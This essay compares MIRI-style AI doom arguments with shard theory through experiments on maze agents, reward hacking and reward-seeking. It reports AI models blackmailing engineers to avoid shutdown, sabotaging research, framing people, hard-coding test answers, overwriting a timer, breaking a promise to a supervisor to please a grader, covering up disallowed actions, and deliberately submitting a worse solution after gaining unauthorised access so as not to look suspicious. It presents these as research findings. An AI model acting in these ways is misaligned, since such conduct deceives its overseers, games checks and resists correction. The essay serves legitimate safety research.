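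### The charge that MIRI's case is untestable

Yudkowsky and Soares used the ice cream example again in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), and added the peacock's tail as another product of evolution that would have been hard to predict. They argue that a mature AI's preferences will be complicated, practically impossible to predict, and "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own". Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu responded on behalf of Mechanize, an AI company, in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025). They write that the company's critics say its work will destroy the world.

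They make much the same argument about the genome as Pope, and add an example of training that works. A child raised where everyone considers it immoral to lend money at interest will very probably come to agree. They also complain that a theory of deep learning is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about future superintelligence.

But the book's online appendix does cite current systems. Its six kinds of evidence for "alien drives" include blackmail by Claude Opus 4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's regular cheating on coding tasks, and ChatGPT's extreme flattery after an update. Barnett and colleagues answer that these behaviours are rare and distinctly human, and so fit a theory of "human drives" better. That objection is reasonable, but it is hard to reconcile with the charge that the theory is untestable. If human-style blackmail counts against alien drives, current systems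 can provide evidence about the theory.

The objection is stronger for good behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares write that a chatbot's friendliness reveals little about its motives, because its makers trained it until it acted friendly. Suppose such a chatbot has a 95% chance of behaving well in ordinary use if they are right, and a 99% chance if Pope is right. Seeing it behave well then favours Pope by a ratio of about 1.04 (0.99/0.95), which would move someone from even odds to roughly 51% confidence in his view. Millions of friendly conversations don't each multiply that ratio, because they come from the same few models. Barnett and colleagues compare this reasoning to suspecting that a coworker who brings in cookies plans to poison the office, but the coworker, unlike the chatbot, wasn't trained to act friendly whatever their motives.

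Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, takes a position between the two. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), he called most current language models "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about future ones. The book predicts that the decisive failure will come after an AI becomes strong enough to win a conflict with humanity, when engineers can no longer correct it. Barnett and colleagues expect a long middle period in which AIs can sometimes resist control and people can still find and fix problems. Observers could check much of this forecast before any catastrophe.

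### How well trained values carry over

Pope's forecast about generalisation is easier to test now than it was in 2023. Kutasov and colleagues studied why Claude 4 models sometimes misbehaved in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They mainly blamed gaps in safety training. Nearly all of that training used ordinary conversations, while the tests gave the model tools to act with. They think the model treated the prompt in such tests as the start of a dramatic story and acted as it predicted an AI in that story would.

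They then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different data and measured its average rate of misbehavior across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Additional training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Refusing to misbehave in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with more explicit ethical reasoning | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
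| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advising users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | about the same as the larger set |

The last row supports Pope's view. In the training data, a person faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice, yet what the model learned carried over to cases where it had to act itself. The second row fits his rule about data less well. Thousands of demonstrations of the desired behaviour had little effect, while a much smaller set of explanations had a far larger one, so the amount of demonstration data was a poor guide to the result.

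Training on dilemmas like those in the tests also failed to reduce misbehaviour in separate audits, whereas the advice training did reduce it. A MIRI-style researcher would have expected the dilemma training to work only narrowly, but has less reason to expect a small set of advice to work so broadly. Laboratories train capabilities directly in many settings, so the Claude 4 failures may only reflect missing safety training, even though they at first seem to fit Yudkowsky's prediction that capabilities will generalise further than alignment. The remedy was closer to Pope's ordinary engineering than to a new paradigm, although Kutasov and colleagues warn that it may work less well on more capable models.

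*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) came closer to isolating the question of which values a training record produces. Before the usual alignment training, the researchers trained models on synthetic documents about a model spec, a statement of how a developer wants its AI to behave. Two models that then received identical alignment training could adopt different values, depending on which spec the documents described. Yudkowsky's premise that the same training can produce different goals therefore holds in a real system. But the researchers chose the direction of the difference in advance, which is the kind of influence Pope expected designers to have.

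By December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how its models work internally, was less encouraged. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also reported that Claude and other systems had carried out cyber exploits against real people and had tried to cover up disallowed actions.

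Poor generalisation counts against Pope's optimism, but shards that are active only in some contexts would produce it, and Yudkowsky also expects alignment to fail to carry over. To tell these two explanations apart, researchers would need to know what guides the model's behaviour in situations where its trained character does not. A mix of other habits, many of them copied from human writing, would favour shard theory, while a single goal that the model pursued consistently across all those situations would favour Yudkowsky.

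## Have experiments told the two views apart?

Shard theorists have made a few forecasts that experiments can check. Turner told Anthis that an agent trained on mazes would probably have one component for going right and another for approaching red things. On AXRP in 2023, Pope made a bolder forecast, that most capable systems built from deep learning would remain collections of context-dependent influences. He had once expected shards to strike every bargain that would benefit them all, which would turn the agent into an expected utility maximiser. He had come to think this would take far too much computation, because the agent would have to predict every context in which each shard might become active.

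Filan, the interviewer, raised the example of a person who keeps Oreos away from herself because she knows she would want to eat them, and Pope explained it in terms of shards. If she put fixed values on Oreos and fitness, she would weigh one against the other and have no reason to hide the Oreos. But if seeing them activates a shard that is otherwise inactive, the values in the shards already active are better served by keeping the Oreos out of sight. An experimenter could look for similar behaviour in an AI. MIRI-style researchers would not be surprised to find it in an early system, since Soares expects the first artificial minds to be a mess. Pope's forecast conflicts with theirs only over whether an AI will still behave this way once it can revise its own values. His forecast also goes further than Turner's position, since Turner had agreed that many shard-based minds would end up resembling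 expected utility maximisers.

### The maze study

In 2023, Turner's team tested something close to his maze prediction. They used a network of 3.5 million parameters that Langosco and colleagues had trained to steer a simulated mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. The mouse started at the bottom left, and during training the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. When Turner's team put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner.

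*Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (2023) describes how the team tried to predict whether the network would go to the cheese or the corner. They looked at mazes with a decision square, where the paths to the two split. They fitted a logistic regression, which estimates the probability of an outcome from several measured factors, to 8,000 mazes and tested it on 2,000 others. It was right 83.3% of the time, compared with 69.1% for always guessing "cheese".

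Before the project began, Turner had proposed testing whether straight-line distance to the cheese affects the mouse's behaviour once path length is taken into account. It did, although a mouse that cared only about reaching its reward quickly would respond only to path length. The strongest factor was how close the cheese lay to the top-right corner, where the mouse had always found it in training. Both results fit a theory in which past rewards determine when an influence is active.

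The team also expected the cheese to attract the mouse less when the decision square was far from the corner, because such a position is less like the ones in which the mouse had earned rewards. In the regression, the cheese attracted the mouse more, and they wrote that they did not understand why. They had expected to find a cheese goal and a corner goal, and for a while they dismissed mazes that fitted neither as exceptions. They later called that a mistake and concluded that the network's goals were richer than those two.

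They had more success inside the network. Eleven channels about halfway through it visibly tracked the position of the cheese. The team could draw the mouse towards a chosen place by changing a single number in one channel, though this worked reliably only in the upper right of the maze. They also recorded the network's activity with and without cheese in view and subtracted the difference as the mouse moved. The mouse then mostly ignored the cheese but could still find its way to the corner. A shard, in shard theory, is roughly an influence like this one, which researchers can turn down separately.

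Before releasing these results, Turner, posting as TurnTrout, invited readers to register forecasts in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*. For one question, readers estimated the probability that the network had a single objective that it planned towards, and their answers ranged from 0.5% to 80%. The person who answered 80% argued from their experience studying a network trained on a related game. None of the forecasters presented their numbers as following from Yudkowsky's or Soares's view, so the exercise did not test a MIRI-style prediction.

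Forecasters also didn't need shard theory to do well. One gave a 70% probability that straight-line distance would have an effect, but only 35% that the decision square's position would, which Turner's team had expected and did not find. A commenter asked whether the team had written down what they would expect if their assumptions were false as well as if they were true, since otherwise they could explain away any failed prediction. Doing so would have helped, because nobody had said which behaviour in a small maze-solver would support MIRI's view.

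### The DreamerV3 proposal

One reader thought the mouse behaved inconsistently because its training method was weak, and proposed repeating the study with DreamerV3, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that builds a model of its environment and uses it to choose actions. The reader predicted that a mouse trained this way would find the cheese in more than 69% of new mazes, and offered even odds on more than 90%. Turner said he would be somewhat surprised by a figure above 90% and very surprised by one above 99%. The exchange ended with the offer of a small bounty, but without an experiment.

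Turner doubted that weakness was the explanation. The network had reached the cheese in nearly every training maze, and so had a version with a quarter as many channels per layer. Even a network trained with cheese placed anywhere in a fifteen-by-fifteen block sometimes went to the corner instead of the cheese.

A mouse that sought the cheese in every maze would have fit neither view well. It would have suggested that stronger algorithms produce a single goal that is active everywhere, which would be evidence against shard theory. But the cheese was the goal the designers intended, and MIRI-style researchers expect training to miss the intended goal. A mouse that ran past the cheese to the corner in every maze would have been better evidence for their view.

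The same reader forecast more broadly that, by the time an AI reaches human-level ability, treating it as a consistent pursuer of outcomes will predict its behaviour better than treating it as a set of shards. Turner offered to bet against this and thought that shards already gave the better account of GPT-4. The two disagree about what people will observe, but they would first have had to agree on definitions, because Turner allows that a shard-based agent can choose actions by their predicted consequences. He denies only that it must search for the highest score on one fixed objective.

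### Turner's claim about reward

Experiments have more strongly challenged Turner's claim that deep reinforcement learning would not produce agents that care primarily about reward, though they might care about it a little. *Reward is not the optimization target* defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably chooses getting reward without completing its task over completing the task without getting reward. A person who fit this definition would give up a pizza to have the reward circuits in her brain fire.

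His reason was that training strengthens the thoughts that lead to reward, and a robot putting rubbish in a bin is thinking about rubbish. He saw no more reason to expect the robot to care about reward than to expect a robot working in a blue room to care about blue walls. In September 2023 he added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly without learning a model of the environment. He also acknowledged in the essay that he had not worked out what happens when reinforcement learning starts from a trained language model, which is how laboratories now build their main systems.

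Reward hacking is apparent evidence against Turner's view. A model hacks its reward when it scores well by means its designers did not intend, for instance by writing code that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers. Turner replied in December 2025 that the term covers two behaviours. He distinguished optimising reward, as when an AI overwrites its reward function to output the largest possible number, from gaming a specification, as when it hard-codes test answers. He thought nearly every observed case was specification gaming. He cited an Anthropic experiment that nudged Claude step by step towards editing its own reward function, which by his count it did in 8 of 33,000 trials.

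The line between gaming a reward function and optimising for reward is not always clear. A commenter described an AI that was told to make a function run faster and instead overwrote the timer to read zero. Another participant counted this as gaming because they classed the timer as an input to the reward function, like a camera. By that standard, an AI can tamper with almost every instrument that measures its work without counting as a reward optimiser.

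Turner also gave up his old argument that an AI would form its main values before it learned what reward was. Language models have read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so they can already be thinking about it when the rewards arrive, and training can strengthen those thoughts. He therefore considered reward optimisation more likely than he had in 2022, but still predicted that ordinary reinforcement learning would not produce it spontaneously. He said he would be proved wrong by a system that chooses reward over task completion more than 70% of the time across varied tasks, without having been taught to, and that also tries to influence the reward signal itself. The last condition makes this test stricter than his 2022 definition, which concerned only the agent's choices.

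### Reward hacking despite perfect labels

In 2025, ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout reported a result that Turner counts as a success for his view (*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*). They prompted a model in a way that encouraged it to hack coding tests, and kept only its honest solutions. They then trained models on those solutions with the encouraging prompt removed. GPT-4o hacked more often after this training, even though every example showed the desired outcome.

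The written reasoning before each answer suggests why. The model mentioned the tests in about half of the 146 examples and said it intended to pass them in 32%. Turner argued that the training had strengthened the habit of thinking about hacking, even though the model had not hacked. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often, hacked less after the training, but still more than after standard training. Azarbal later reversed the method by generating answers under prompts that discourage misbehaviour, then training the model on those answers under more permissive prompts.

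Turner said that thinking of reward as something that strengthens computations had helped him predict that this line of research would succeed. Commenters on *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* disputed how much credit this way of thinking deserved. Oliver Daniels pointed out that researchers had long worried about systems that earn high reward for the wrong reasons. Someone replied that in those older scenarios the hidden motive earns the reward, whereas in this experiment the model picked up a habit that earned no reward. Another commenter thought many people would have predicted the result from a description of the experiment, but that Turner's way of thinking deserved credit for suggesting the experiment.

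The result doesn't separate the camps. Yudkowsky's complaint that a loss function scores only outward behaviour would also lead someone to expect that a model could learn the wrong lesson from perfect outcomes. It isn't a clean test of Turner's mechanism either, because the models learned by imitating complete examples whose reasoning included thoughts about passing tests. One commenter distinguished strengthening written reasoning from strengthening the hidden computation that produced it, since a network might learn to write the same words through a different computation. Another suggested training on the answers alone and guessed that most of the extra hacking would vanish. If it didn't, Turner's case would be considerably stronger.

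### Changing what a model believes about its grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, July 2026) comes closest to testing whether models pursue reward. The researchers, from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, tested whether changing a model's beliefs about its grader (the automated process that scores its outputs) changes how the model behaves. They couldn't just state the new belief in the prompt, because capable models often recognise such statements as a test.

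Instead, the researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented articles, memos and manuals. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards a compact way of writing loops in code, while OpenAI's leadership prefers the longer way. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. They then gave both copies the same coding tasks. The disagreement between authorities mattered because, in earlier trials, models that learned only what one authority wanted tended to treat the others as wanting it too.

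Let R be how often a copy uses style *f*, G the grader and D the opposing authority, with subscripts for the style each prefers. The researchers measured reward-seeking as

Δ = logit R(G prefers f, D prefers not-f) − logit R(G prefers not-f, D prefers f)

where logit *p* = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). This scale keeps differences visible when a rate is close to 0 or 1. A positive Δ means that the model sides with the grader. To check the measure, they trained three models to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short coding tasks, it picked out the right authority each time.

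They then applied it to snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model taken during a reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the snapshots sided with the grader more as training went on, while their preferences among users, leadership and a fictional EU law changed comparatively little. In another test, a model had to promise its supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then found it needed the tool to finish the task.

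| Snapshot of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward task completion | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | about 0.7 |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | about 4.2 |

The researchers also tested an open model, gpt-oss-120b, that others had trained to hack rewards. It shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified version. A hacking version of another model, Kimi K2.5, shifted far less. The companion post, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues' *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), points out that a model can hack rewards without seeking reward. It might skip difficult tests out of habit, for example, without considering its grader's preference.

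### Whether this is what Turner denied

The o3 results count against the blue-wall comparison, because during ordinary reinforcement learning the grader gained influence over the model in a way that the other authorities did not. Højmark and colleagues also report Anthropic's finding that weakening Claude Fable 5's internal representation of its grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward. That intervention resembles the maze team's subtraction of the cheese, but it targeted the grader instead.

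But the study does not test the choice in Turner's definition, between completing the task and pleasing the grader. A model that breaks its promise does both, and either style of loop gets the program written. To test Turner's claim, researchers could instil the belief that the grader rewards an output that leaves the task undone. One transcript comes close to this test. A late snapshot, asked for a random odd number, noticed stray text about a grader that rewarded even numbers and answered 4. The researchers chose that transcript as an illustration, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens. Turner's 2025 forecast also requires models to tamper with their reward, which the snapshots did not have to do to score highly on the study's measure.

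Højmark and colleagues' measure also does not distinguish a model that values its grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other goal, for example by avoiding modification. Turner's claim is about the first kind of model. The second is much closer to what MIRI-style researchers fear, and a shard theorist would need to explain how the protected goal came to govern the model's behaviour across so many situations.

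Even an AI that cared only about reward would not confirm the MIRI-style view, because Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to miss its target and produce goals that nobody could have predicted. This AI would pursue the quantity its designers specified. Turner noted in 2022 that an algorithm that produced such an AI would, in a literal sense, solve one alignment problem, since the agent would pursue its stated objective. The AI could still harm people by seizing control of its reward, but they could have predicted the goal that led it to do so.

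Shard theorists can explain the result fairly easily. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a particular kind of task, and suggest that a model might reason about graders when coding and rely on other habits in conversation. A shard for grader approval would look like this. But this explanation comes after the fact, since shard theorists did not predict in 2022 that this shard would grow so strong.

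### Do present systems count as evidence?

Some defenders of the MIRI-style position reply that none of these experiments could have decided the matter. Thane Ruthenis (2023), in *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, argued that the classic warnings concern systems that can model the world and plot towards distant outcomes as humans do, and that humans are the only known example. Ruthenis accepted the optimists' account of language models as bundles of trained responses, but concluded that such models were not the systems anyone had been worried about. He argued that the same limits made these models safe and kept them less capable than people, so a laboratory that removed the limits to increase capability would also remove the safety.

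Turner objected that people can also generalise from humans that intelligent beings tend to care about others and don't destroy the world. He wanted a shared cause that would give future AIs the dangerous trait, not just an analogy. Later in the exchange, Ruthenis said that each camp generalises from a comparison that may not hold, and that researchers can't tell which camp is right until they can study a generally intelligent AI or have a formal theory of one.

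Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thought it was an overstatement to say that current AIs provide nearly no relevant data. He agreed that well-behaved chatbots reveal little about more powerful systems, but thought careful experiments on models trained to have a particular flaw could reveal a lot. He also thought there was about a 15% chance that AIs would automate research while doing all their serious planning in text that people could read. Ruthenis conceded that his title might have been too strong but mostly stood by it.

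Ruthenis's position has become harder to hold since 2023. He forecast that language models would make no great scientific discoveries, but they have since proved major theorems. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's report that Claude Mythos gained unauthorised access to a task's correct answers and then submitted a deliberately worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A model that conceals its actions in order to influence what people believe is doing at least some of the plotting that Ruthenis thought was beyond language models. Such models are now relevant evidence by his own account of which systems matter.

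Another critic rejected the sharp division between systems that are generally intelligent and systems that are not. This critic wrote that an AI might have needed to be as wilful as a chimpanzee before it was as useful as a language model, but that this turned out not to be the case. On this approach, researchers would measure whether models pursue goals more consistently as their ability increases. The o3 snapshots provide several data points for such a comparison, for one influence, the grader, on a narrow set of tasks.
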